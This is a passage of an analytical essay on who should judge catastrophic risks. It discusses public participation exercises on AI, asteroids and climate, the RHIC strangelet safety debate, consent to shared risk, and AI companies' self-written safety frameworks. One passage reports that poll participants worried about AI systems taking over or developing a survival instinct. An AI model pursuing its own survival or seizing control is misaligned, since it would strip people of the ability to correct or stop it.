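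Slovic's argument is stronger on questions of values. A person who cares more about people alive now than about possible future people hasn't made a mistake that an expert could correct. But some apparent differences in values may come from different beliefs about the facts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts strongly favour targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income. The public may value security more, or it may expect more people to lose their jobs. Giving both groups the same forecast and asking them again would help distinguish these explanations.

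### Findings that would settle it

The cheapest useful experiment would repeat the odds test with experts and superforecasters, asking a random half of each group for percentages and the other half for odds. If the two halves' medians differed by less than a factor of two or three, the experts' and superforecasters' figures would deserve more weight than the public's. If the medians differed by a factor of thousands, nobody would have a good reason to defer to an expert's estimate of 6%.

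Researchers can also score forecasts of unlikely events in bulk. Suppose they ask 1,000 unrelated questions about events that each have about a 1% chance of happening within a year. About ten will happen, so someone who answers 5% every time, and so expects 50, will clearly score badly. If lay people did as well as experts after some training, the case for leaving estimates of small probabilities to experts would be weaker. The tournament's next large set of answers, due in 2030, may also show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold a distinctive view of extinction.

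The most informative study of the public's values would be a deliberative poll that asks Parfit's question before and after deliberation. Organisers would draw people at random, brief one group with researchers who stress future generations and another with critics who stress people now alive, and then let each group question the other side's speakers. A comparable group would answer the same surveys without deliberating. If the two briefed groups ended up with similar views and still held them six months later, those views would have a good claim to be the public's considered judgement. If each group adopted the opinion of the speakers it heard first, the organisers' choice of who spoke first would have determined the result.

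## Does public input change decisions?

Even a well-considered public judgement changes a decision only if someone with the power to decide acts on it. Six exercises between 2014 and 2026, on AI, asteroids and climate change, give some idea of when that happens. They ranged from online polls to a global assembly, and can be compared by who framed the question, who took part, what power the participants had, and what changed as a result. It is often hard to tell whether an exercise changed anything, because an organisation may do what participants wanted for its own reasons.

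### A thousand Americans and OpenAI

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, which designs ways for the public to influence new technology, asked 1,000 Americans what they wanted from AI safety. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience". It would join a discussion with some of the participants, consider the results and reply to them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the procedure:

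1. The organisers recruited a sample that matched the US census on age, gender, income and region. They told people that the process would inform decisions at leading AI companies.
2. They wrote 92 statements, each naming something that people might want to ensure so that AI is safe for them. Participants added another 44, for a total of 136 after moderation.
3. Participants saw two statements at a time and picked the one they preferred. Each statement's score, from 0 to 100, is roughly its chance of beating another statement chosen at random.
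4. Six participants joined a roundtable with OpenAI, where they talked about their own experience and commented on the recommendations.

The organisers concluded that people want regulation, care more about good governance than about any specific risk, want to avoid relying too much on technology they don't understand, and worry about misuse.

Participants wrote only a third of the statements but all of the top five. If authorship made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 330. This is good evidence that letting outsiders add to a list improves it. But some of these five were very general, such as the wish that AI should "help (not hurt) people", and general statements are easier to prefer than specific ones.

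The conclusions are less secure than they sound. The organisers say that people "categorically" reject unregulated AI, but the least popular statement, which called for abolishing regulations, scored 20, meaning it still won about one comparison in five. A demand to regulate AI like nuclear weapons came third from last, with 35. The finding about overreliance depends heavily on the top statement, which asked for people to understand AI fully and also warned against relying on it, so it is unclear which half voters liked. The three statements about AI's effects on thinking skills ranked twelfth out of 15 categories on average. The roundtable gave this finding some support, as one member compared chatbots to GPS, which has stopped people memorising routes, and said she saw herself becoming dependent.

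Participants gave some weight to the more extreme dangers. Ten statements dealt with advanced AI, such as systems that take over or develop a survival instinct. On average, these statements ranked sixth among the 15 categories and third among the 11 that described types of harm, behind misuse and unreliable performance.

However, the organisers had deleted statements they "could not action on", including the most extreme remedy, a participant's view that humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all. This made sense for their purpose, which was to find out which tests of language models the public wanted. But the other participants never got to vote on that view, and anyone assessing the risk from AI would want to know how many people would rather not build it. Outsiders can at least see the problem, because the organisers published their criteria and the example.

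The Collective Intelligence Project recommended that companies monitor the effects of AI after release, test for overreliance, show that they enforce their usage policies, share data on how people use their products, explain the technology in plain language, and set up lasting forums for public input. OpenAI had promised only to listen and reply, and it replied in two paragraphs. It agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work already under way, including grants to ten teams for experiments in democratic input and a network of outside testers. It said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but it did not answer them one by one or set any deadlines.

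OpenAI later did several things on the list. Since 2024 it has published reports on misuse it detected and accounts it banned. In 2025 it released research with the MIT Media Lab on emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and a study with outside economists of what people use it for. By then governments, journalists and researchers were asking for similar information, so it is unclear how much the poll contributed, if anything. It would be easier to tell if OpenAI had said in 2023 which recommendations it accepted and when it would act on them.

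### Rules for chatbots

Public input to AI companies has most clearly affected how their models behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project published *Collective Constitutional AI*, a study in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a platform that identifies statements with support across groups that otherwise disagree.

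Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

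That model was for research only. But when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its product. The change was small, and Anthropic chose which principle to adopt, but this is one of the few cases in which outsiders can trace an idea from a public vote to a company's rules.

In August 2025 OpenAI reported a similar exercise on its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries compared possible answers to contentious questions and explained their preferences. OpenAI found that they mostly agreed with the Spec, and it revised some passages where they didn't. It rejected other changes. For example, some participants would have let the models write political material tailored to particular groups, but OpenAI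 thought the danger of mass persuasion was too great. This account was more useful than OpenAI's 2023 reply because readers could see where the company had overruled the public and judge its reasons.

Both companies could be open-minded about these rules because they can change a bad rule in the next version, and most of the harm before then is limited. Users who disagree can also choose different settings, so one gets a blunt chatbot and another a polite one. A limit on extinction risk can't work like this, because everyone lives with the same risk whether or not they use the product, and nobody can reverse extinction.

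A limit on risk may also cost a company far more than a rule about how its chatbot behaves. Suppose a company is willing to release a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the public would tolerate only 0.1%. The company might have to delay a product worth billions of dollars, and changing how the chatbot talks to people wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The two kinds of rule overlap, because a rule against helping people make biological weapons governs a model's behaviour and also reduces catastrophic risk. But neither exercise asked participants which models the companies should build or how dangerous a model may be.

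### NASA's asteroid forums

NASA's forums on asteroids came closer to the subject of existential risk. In November 2014 about 180 laypeople spent a day in Phoenix or Boston discussing asteroids in small groups, with facilitators and background material. NASA had commissioned the forums from the Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology network (ECAST), a group of universities, science museums and policy organisations.

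Participants discussed how to detect asteroids and what to do about one on course for Earth. Possible responses included evacuating people, hitting the asteroid with a spacecraft, slowly pulling it off course with a spacecraft's gravity, and using a nuclear explosion. They also compared two designs for NASA's Asteroid Redirect Mission. Under Option A, a robotic spacecraft would capture a whole small asteroid and move it into orbit around the Moon. Under Option B, it would pick up a boulder from a larger asteroid and bring that back.

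Most participants preferred Option B, and NASA chose it in March 2015. But public input may not have changed the decision, because NASA also had technical reasons for choosing Option B. It would test more of the skills needed for a journey to Mars, and it allowed a choice among several boulders once the spacecraft arrived.

Suppose someone thought beforehand that the forums had a 50% chance of determining NASA's decision, and that without them NASA had a 60% chance of choosing Option B anyway. Learning that NASA chose Option B should raise her estimate that the forums determined the decision from 50% to only about 63%. A record of what NASA's managers preferred before the forums, and of what they said when they saw the results, would be much better evidence than the match between the forums' preference and NASA's choice.

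The forums were scheduled before the choice between two versions of the mission, so residents could have influenced it. But they weren't asked whether asteroids deserve the money more than pandemics do. In 2017 the Trump administration proposed cancelling the mission, and NASA wound it down, so the decision residents may have influenced didn't last.

### The Global Assembly at COP26

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis tried to represent the whole world. Its core group of 100 people deliberated online for 68 hours between October and December 2021. The organisers asked them how humanity can address the crisis in a fair and effective way.

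*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers chose the assembly's members. A lottery picked locations around the world, and a community organisation near each one recruited candidates. A second lottery selected members from these candidates so that the group roughly matched humanity in geography, income, age, gender, education and attitudes to climate change. With seats allotted by population, India could expect about 18 of the 100 members, whereas it has one of the 40 on the UN's scientific panel on AI.

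The community organisations also provided internet access, translation and payment, without which many members couldn't have taken part. Members mostly talked in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator, and a committee of nine experts oversaw the learning material. Even so, some members thought their task was to learn, not to deliberate. Others had poor internet connections or lived in war zones. Groups exchanged ideas with each other in English, which put many members at a disadvantage. The proceedings also show few challenges to mainstream ideas about sustainability.

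The members had no formal power over COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow that November. The organisers wanted the assembly to "dock" with the summit, or connect with its existing procedures, so that delegates would hear the members' recommendations. Curato and colleagues conclude that the assembly took "significant first steps" towards becoming an actor in global climate governance. They also find concrete effects on members' everyday lives and say the assembly reached a variety of audiences.

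These effects did not include a change in what governments agreed, and the timing made one unlikely. The members began work less than four weeks before the summit opened, when most governments had already submitted their climate pledges and settled their negotiating positions. A minister convinced by the assembly in Glasgow would have had to persuade her own government and then nearly 200 others.

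The evaluation openly reports these and other weaknesses, but the evaluators were not entirely detached from the assembly. The lead author had chaired one of its advisory committees, and another evaluator had taken notes during its sessions. They declared no conflicts of interest.

John Dryzek, a political theorist and early advocate of a global citizens' assembly, defends it in the foreword by comparing it with the alternatives. In his view, the UN's public consultations on the Sustainable Development Goals were haphazard and mostly inconsequential, while campaign groups do valuable work but don't represent the world's population. This is a good defence of the assembly as a way to find out what a cross-section of humanity thinks, but a weaker defence of its power, because an assembly can be far more representative than a consultation and still not affect the negotiations.

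### A citizens' track at the UN

Campaigners are now trying to give public deliberation a regular place in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Davies and Colom (2025), in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, made the case nine months before the first meeting in Geneva. The UN then invited written submissions, and Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, asked it to do the following:

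- Display the results of existing public discussions of AI, and let citizens in current ones question experts by video link.
- Identify questions that need wider deliberation, and invite citizens' assemblies around the world to send their conclusions to the 2027 Dialogue.
- Include affected communities in checking whether governments and others keep their commitments.
- Help civil society groups from poorer countries with problems such as funding and visas.
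- In later years, give a transnational assembly a place in the programme, and track how public input has shaped the discussions.

The campaign got some visibility in July 2026. It launched its white paper at an official side event, a breakfast roundtable that people could also attend online, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*. The roundtable was one of 59 side events. The campaigners also displayed more than 80 case studies at the AI for Good summit, a separate event that opened in the same building when the Dialogue was ending.

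The main meeting was still for governments and organisations. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* explains that other groups needed accreditation and that nobody could attend purely in a personal capacity. A citizen chosen by lot would therefore have needed an organisation to register her. Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute, who supports the campaign, said that an otherwise inclusive forum had left citizens and industry "outside the room".

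The United Nations says inclusion means a genuine opportunity to contribute and "to see those contributions reflected in outcomes". It published the written submissions it received and says they helped shape the agenda. It also arranged travel support for some participants from developing countries. This partly met one of the campaign's requests, though the campaign may not have been the reason. But its list of initiatives announced in Geneva, which includes a pledge on child safety and a network for training and expertise, has no citizens' track.

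Other participants in that week's events doubted that the UN system meets its own standard. At a meeting reported by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that works on technology and human rights, four discussion groups agreed that international bodies had created forums for exchanging views. But they thought these bodies had not been open enough about how contributions affect the results, and had not moved from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency". Their agreement isn't surprising, since people who attend such meetings tend to want more participation. But their complaint about openness is easy to test. The UN could publish a table showing which proposals it accepted, which it rejected and why.

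It is too early to say that the campaign has failed, because the next Dialogue is not until May 2027. At the end of July, Connected by Data (2026), where Davies works and which is the campaign's interim secretariat, said it hoped that hundreds of community assemblies would contribute to that Dialogue, but that the next steps had no dedicated budget. The campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, lists about 30 supporting organisations. In September the campaign held or scheduled workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for the assemblies. Even with good materials, the assemblies will need someone at the UN to receive their conclusions before governments settle the agenda.

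A citizens' track might not make extinction a higher priority either. The UN asked organisations to choose up to four of its seven themes. Davies chose capacity-building, AI's wider effects on society, compatibility between different countries' rules, and transparency and accountability, but not "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". That is a reasonable choice for a group that wants people to have more control over AI in their lives, but people worried about human extinction would probably have chosen differently. The group will also help decide which questions the assemblies discuss.

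### Participation-washing

Some critics think such exercises can do harm even when they don't affect decisions. Mona Sloane and her co-authors warned of "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). A company or agency can use people's time and ideas, present the result as more democratic than it is, and keep all the control. Participants may get little in return, while the organisation gains a better product or reputation.

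The charge fits best when organisers promise influence and then can't show any. The Americans in the 2023 poll were told that their answers would inform decisions at leading AI companies, but OpenAI had agreed only to consider and respond to them. OpenAI did what it had agreed to do, so this doesn't prove bad faith. But its reply cited the exercise, along with other evidence, to show that it was listening to the public. If a company gets credit for consulting people whether or not it follows their advice, it has little reason to take the harder recommendations seriously.

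An unchanged decision doesn't by itself prove washing, because the advice may have been bad. OpenAI, for instance, was entitled to reject tailored political material in 2025, and was right to disclose that it had. A better sign is that organisers advertise the participation but won't say what they did with the results.

Defenders reply that advisory exercises leave a public record and build skills, such as recruiting members in remote places, translating technical evidence and running a discussion across time zones. The Global Assembly's organisers had to learn much of this as they went along. According to Davies, a successor linked to the 2025 climate summit in Brazil brought together 100 people chosen by lot, who spent more than 40 hours learning, and its organisers worked with the host government. Working with the host gives an assembly better access than arriving with recommendations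 after a summit has begun.

Records also make it easier to hold organisations to account. Because the Collective Intelligence Project published its statements, its rules for deleting them and OpenAI's reply, anyone can compare the recommendations with what OpenAI did later. But somebody has to do so, and a record alone doesn't give the participants more power. Organisations can also use the promise of better exercises in future to excuse any number of weak ones. A fair test is whether each new exercise comes earlier in the decision, or gets a fuller answer, than the one before. OpenAI passed that test between 2023 and 2025, since its second answer explained specific changes and refusals.

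Davies argues in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that ordinary people can take part in technical discussions of global problems, and the Global Assembly supports this. He also makes the much stronger claim that inclusive models of participation cut through geopolitical and corporate gridlock, but the evidence from COP26 doesn't show that public participation broke any deadlock between governments.

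### What the exercises have in common

The table sets the six exercises side by side:

| Exercise | Who framed the question | Who took part | What power they had | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk priorities for OpenAI, 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project | 1,000 Americans, six of them at a roundtable | OpenAI promised to consider the results and reply | A general reply; some later steps match the recommendations, but the cause is unclear |
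| Anthropic's chatbot rules, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic chose what to adopt | A research model, and one principle in Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | OpenAI | More than 1,000 people in several countries | OpenAI chose what to adopt | Several revisions, with reasons for refusing others |
| NASA's asteroid forums, 2014 | NASA and ECAST | About 180 people in two US cities | Advice before a decision | NASA made the choice most participants preferred, but had its own reasons |
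| Global Assembly, 2021 | The assembly's organisers | 100 people chosen by lottery worldwide | Recommendations to a summit | Recognition and effects on members, but no demonstrated change in the agreement |
| Citizens' Track campaign, 2026 | The UN set the themes | Accredited organisations and governments | Written proposals and a side event | Visibility, but no citizens' track so far |

The effect of public input was easiest to trace when one organisation controlled the decision, hadn't yet made it, and could easily accept the advice. Anthropic could add a principle to its constitution without asking anyone else. The Global Assembly was far more representative, but its recommendations needed the support of governments that had mostly decided already.

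A British exercise in 2025 fits the same pattern. The Department for Education commissioned a toolkit that teachers used to hold classroom discussions about AI. More than 1,000 students contributed over six weeks, and many stressed that their relationships with teachers were important. Davies, whose organisation worked on the project, says the exercise led to changes in the government's standards for generative AI in schools. The department had a narrow question and the authority to act on the answer.

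General public opinion seems to have less effect. Davies also cites surveys in which the share of people in the UK who wanted laws on AI rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but the government still hadn't produced one. Ministers could support a law in principle and disagree about what it should require, so even a large majority in a survey didn't force them to decide.

These are only a few cases, and organisers are more likely to publicise an exercise that achieved something. Traceable influence may also be a poor measure of total influence. An assembly could change how officials think over ten years even if no document repeats its wording, and a company could adopt a participant's sentence without changing its product. Researchers could look for slower effects by interviewing officials before an exercise and several years afterwards, along with comparable officials who had no contact with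 it.

The more serious limitation is what the organisers put up for discussion. None agreed to keep a risk below a level the participants chose. For example, OpenAI can let the public edit its rules on political conversation and still decide by itself whether its next model is safe enough to build.

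## Who may accept a risk on everyone's behalf?

Long before AI companies did, physicists had to decide whether something they were building could destroy the world. In 1999 the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. In *Scientific American* that July, the physicist Frank Wilczek compared one hypothetical product of the collisions to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He thought a disaster was "not plausible", but according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), questions about safety still spread through the media.

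Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Three theorists connected with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote their own assessment. Both groups concluded that the experiment was safe.

### The Moon as evidence

The hypothetical product was a strangelet, a lump of matter made partly of strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how it might sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

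The main evidence against a strangelet disaster at RHIC came from cosmic rays, fast particles that have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, estimate that iron nuclei have collided there about 10²⁸ times, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned over the collider's ten-year life. Since the Moon has survived, dangerous strangelets must be extremely rare or impossible.

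This argument has a gap. A strangelet created on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it stopped, as Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* explains. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could start almost at rest and survive. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and eventually destroy them, causing extra explosions that astronomers would notice. Astronomers see no such extra explosions, which limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet to less than 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision. Over the collider's planned ten years, the chance of disaster is therefore below 2 in 100 million.

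### 120 expected deaths

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) accepted that the danger might well be zero but denied that this bound was reassuring. He multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. By the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public.

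His multiplication is correct, and the same method gives very different results for the other bounds in the two assessments:

| Assessment and assumptions | Highest chance of disaster over ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| CERN theorists, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| CERN theorists, very slow destruction of the Earth | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
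| Brookhaven, less favourable | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, less favourable still | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The Brookhaven physicists also tried the most pessimistic assumptions, under which the Moon's survival gives no useful limit at all.

Kent then compared the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste. Under the official guidelines, operators were to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. If such an accident kills five, the tolerated risk is five expected deaths per million years. Extinction would kill six billion people, so its chance would have to be about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year to give the same expected deaths, which he rounds to 10⁻¹⁵. The CERN theorists' main bound works out at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, about two million times higher. If humanity would otherwise survive for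 a billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time and each living a century, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, and the acceptable chance falls to 10⁻²² a year.

These stricter limits are less convincing than the figure of 120 because they take one strict policy as the standard, even though governments tolerate far more deaths from cars than from nuclear waste. The figure of 120 requires only a judgement about whether an experiment like this would be worth 120 lives.

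Alvaro de Rújula, one of the CERN theorists, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He would have been right if Kent had presented 120 deaths as a forecast, because a bound is the highest risk that the evidence fails to rule out, and the real risk may be far lower. But someone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance has to be willing to run the experiment even if the risk is that high.

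The physicists had also misread their own numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but their bound of 2 in a billion a year allows up to about a 63% chance that the Earth would be destroyed in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review called a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 a "comfortable margin of error". Kent made a mistake too. He doubled one of Brookhaven's bounds, and corrected it in 2015 after Eric Johnson, a law professor, questioned the figure.

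### The case from theory

The best reply is that the case for safety never depended mainly on the bounds. In their revised paper, Jaffe and colleagues point out that a disaster would require all of the following:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk, although searches have found no sign of it.
- Very small lumps of it last long enough to be dangerous, although theory suggests that they would be unstable.
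- Its most stable form has a negative charge, although a positive one is overwhelmingly more likely.
- Collisions between heavy nuclei can produce it, although they are a poor way to do so and probably work even less well at the new collider's energy than at lower ones.

If each of these had an independent chance of 1 in 1,000, the chance of all four would be one in a trillion, or 0.006 expected deaths. They aren't fully independent, because the arguments against them rely on the same theory of how quarks behave. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examines the safety case for CERN's later and more powerful collider, also considers the possibility that the argument is wrong. It assumes for the sake of discussion that only one such argument in 10,000 contains a serious error. To meet Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year for ten years, the chance of disaster if there is an error would then have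 to be below one in ten billion, which may be true but needs a separate argument.

Kent notes that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments convincing. The experiment was very probably safe, and his more lasting objection is to who judged its safety. Someone has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, which is the problem of inductive risk again. Here that decision rested on "the personal risk criteria of scientists" whom the laboratory had chosen. As a wartime precedent, Kent cites Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, who reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of destroying the world had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, suggested that Compton had made the number up.

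After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven physicists removed their reassuring descriptions of the bounds on the risk and wrote that they weren't trying to decide what risk was acceptable. That was proper for physicists, but nobody else in the process had decided it either. Kent understood that the government had approved the collider based partly on the first version of their paper, and he knew of no attempt by the laboratory to seek approval again.

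Some officials at the two laboratories had considered an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent answered that the owners of a factory that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't defend it by pointing out that far more people die naturally. He wanted people to agree on risk limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the result to check whether the experiment met those limits.

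### Who could have objected

Johnson (2016) shows in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that US law largely leaves federal agencies to decide whether the risks of their own experiments are acceptable, so an American who feared the collider had little chance of stopping it in court. The government is immune from most lawsuits unless it agrees to them. One statute lets people sue for negligence, but it exempts policy decisions and provides only money after the harm has happened. Another lets courts review agencies' actions, but it was written mainly for regulations and rulings, so judges can easily decline to apply it to experiments.

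The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often intervene against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Johnson argues that agencies judge the risks of their own projects badly because they want the projects to go ahead, and he would have judges examine those risks without deferring to the agency. One advantage of a court over a vote is that a single person with a good argument can make the laboratory answer it. But people in Brazil or Kenya have given an American judge no more authority to accept a risk on their behalf than they have given the laboratory.

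### Consent

In medical research, the person who bears a risk is normally the one who may accept it. Researchers have to explain the danger, and the patient can refuse. Nobody has that choice with a risk to all of humanity, since a person who refuses is in as much danger as one who agrees. Johnson cites an old English case in which a landowner who stored something dangerous did so "at his peril", because he would have to compensate his neighbours. An irreversible global catastrophe would also harm people who hadn't taken the risk, and nobody could compensate them.

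Requiring everyone's consent would forbid almost everything. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 0.03%. As with the five laboratories, a single objector could block something beneficial, such as a defence against asteroids.

Consent to a shared risk has to be collective, so some people will bear a risk they voted against. How much risk the group accepts can depend heavily on how it combines its members' views. In Undark's *Risky Science and Public Consent* (2024), the bioethicist Alta Charo suggests averaging the levels of risk that people tolerate. Suppose nine people in ten would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and the tenth would accept one in a hundred. The average is about one in a thousand, a thousand times more than most of them would accept. The median is one in a million, and it would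 stay there however much risk the tenth person accepted.

### Everyone affected, including the unborn

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, so the staff of a laboratory or the citizens of one country can't authorise a danger to the whole world. One difficulty is that who is affected depends on what the group decides. Cancelling the collider at Brookhaven, for example, would have affected hardly anyone outside physics. The natural solution is to count everyone whom any of the options might affect, which for a risk of extinction means everyone alive.

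"Everyone" also seems to include people who haven't been born. On Kent's figures, they would outnumber the living by more than ten million to one. If a guardian cast an equal vote for each of them, the guardian would always outvote the living.

It is also hard to say how extinction would affect future generations. Kent thinks that both they and the living would bear the loss, but concedes that this raises difficulties, because people who never exist can't suffer. These difficulties don't arise in the slow version of the collider disaster. A strangelet might take years or much longer to consume the Earth, so it could kill people who were born after the experiment and never had a chance to object.

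A minimum standard of protection is more practical than votes. The British guidelines on nuclear waste required operators to protect people at any time in the future at least as well as people alive now. That rule covers how to treat people who will exist, but not how much it matters that others might never exist. Kent thought policy on this should follow the majority view, which he warned might differ from his own. The surveys on extinction and near-extinction suggest he was right to warn of this, and his limit of 10⁻²² may be stricter than the public would choose.

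Caution isn't always in future people's interests, because they would benefit from the knowledge that experiments produce. Kent allows that a small chance of a hugely valuable discovery could offset a small chance of disaster.

### Pamuk's case for a public veto

Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, thinks citizens should decide whether dangerous research goes ahead. She told Undark that scientists mostly make this decision themselves, and that it should include everyone the research affects. She suggests selecting citizens at random, as courts select juries, and paying them for their time. She has also proposed a "science court", in which experts who disagree argue their cases before a citizen jury. In the usual citizens' assembly, by contrast, members mainly talk to one another. A science court would have suited the collider, because Kent could have questioned the physicists about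 their "comfortable margin" before the machine started.

Pamuk (2022) argues in *Politics and expertise* that the public has a right to withdraw funding from some research that is both very dangerous and very uncertain. She thinks that the past benefits of science don't give scientists an unlimited right to inquire, and she would let citizens ban research altogether.

*Risk and Fear* (Pamuk, 2021) begins with the ethics of research on human subjects and extends it to technologies that endanger people outside the laboratory. Pamuk defends stopping research because of the harm its later use might do. She also thinks public fear can sometimes justify a restriction before there is enough evidence of danger. Fear is bad for the people who feel it, and a government shouldn't ignore it merely because the science is unsettled. But fear can also come from a false rumour, and a ban based on such fear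 may lead to deaths.

Charo's example is a mosquito engineered to stop malaria. Some people have told her they were afraid that its bite would genetically engineer them and turn them into mosquitoes. She wants the public to say how much it values a benefit and how much risk it will accept, and then to leave the rest to regulators and technical advisers. She also expects insurers to influence what goes ahead, because research that nobody will insure doesn't happen. Pamuk replies that if people misunderstand the science, scientists should explain it better, and that going ahead despite their fears will make them trust science less.

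The two positions are closer than they sound. Under both, the public would judge how much a benefit is worth, and Charo accepts that many questions are partly technical and partly about values. They differ over who makes the final decision when the public remains afraid. Charo's position is more persuasive for a mosquito that could save many lives, because the fear she describes is mistaken and giving in to it could mean losing those lives. It is less persuasive for the collider, because the laboratory was asking everyone to accept a risk for knowledge that most of them hadn't asked for, and it would have lost little by waiting for a jury.

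A right to withdraw public money is powerful only where the public is paying. Brookhaven couldn't have built its collider without government funding, but the leading AI companies rely mainly on investors and customers.

### Limits that companies write themselves

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped run two Cambridge centres on the future of technology, argues that AI still lacks institutions with the authority to judge its most serious risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) is named after the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI, Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights. Even a risk that low would fail Kent's test, because a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to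 800 expected deaths.

The companies' policies define their limits differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The framework doesn't specify how small the remaining chance of severe harm must be.

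At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and the board can overrule the leadership. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to disclose the change publicly and to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, weakened that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models. Under version 2, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling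 Officer made the final decision on releasing a model, and had to share that decision before release with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Employees could report violations anonymously.

These policies are better than no written limit, and they are more explicit than anything Brookhaven had in 1999. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its promises. But everyone with a formal power to object belongs to the company or to a body it created, and the company can rewrite the limit when it becomes burdensome. Anthropic did this openly in Version 3.0. Its reason, that stopping alone may achieve little, is serious, but the people who bear the risk had no part in deciding whether it was good enough.

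### The dispute over pace in 2026

By September 2026, some of the strongest objections came from inside the industry. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to back an international slowdown (Landemore, 2026). The employees are no more representative of humanity than the physicists were, but their warning is hard to dismiss as ignorance or self-interest, because many of them know the systems well and earn their living from them. Their appeal to a government also suggests that they didn't expect their employers to slow down on their own.

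On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI models to improve more slowly. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to its systems. He also called for "democratic coordination" on shared safety limits, and for coordination between countries. Within hours Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and made the same pledge about evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, wrote "Dario is right".

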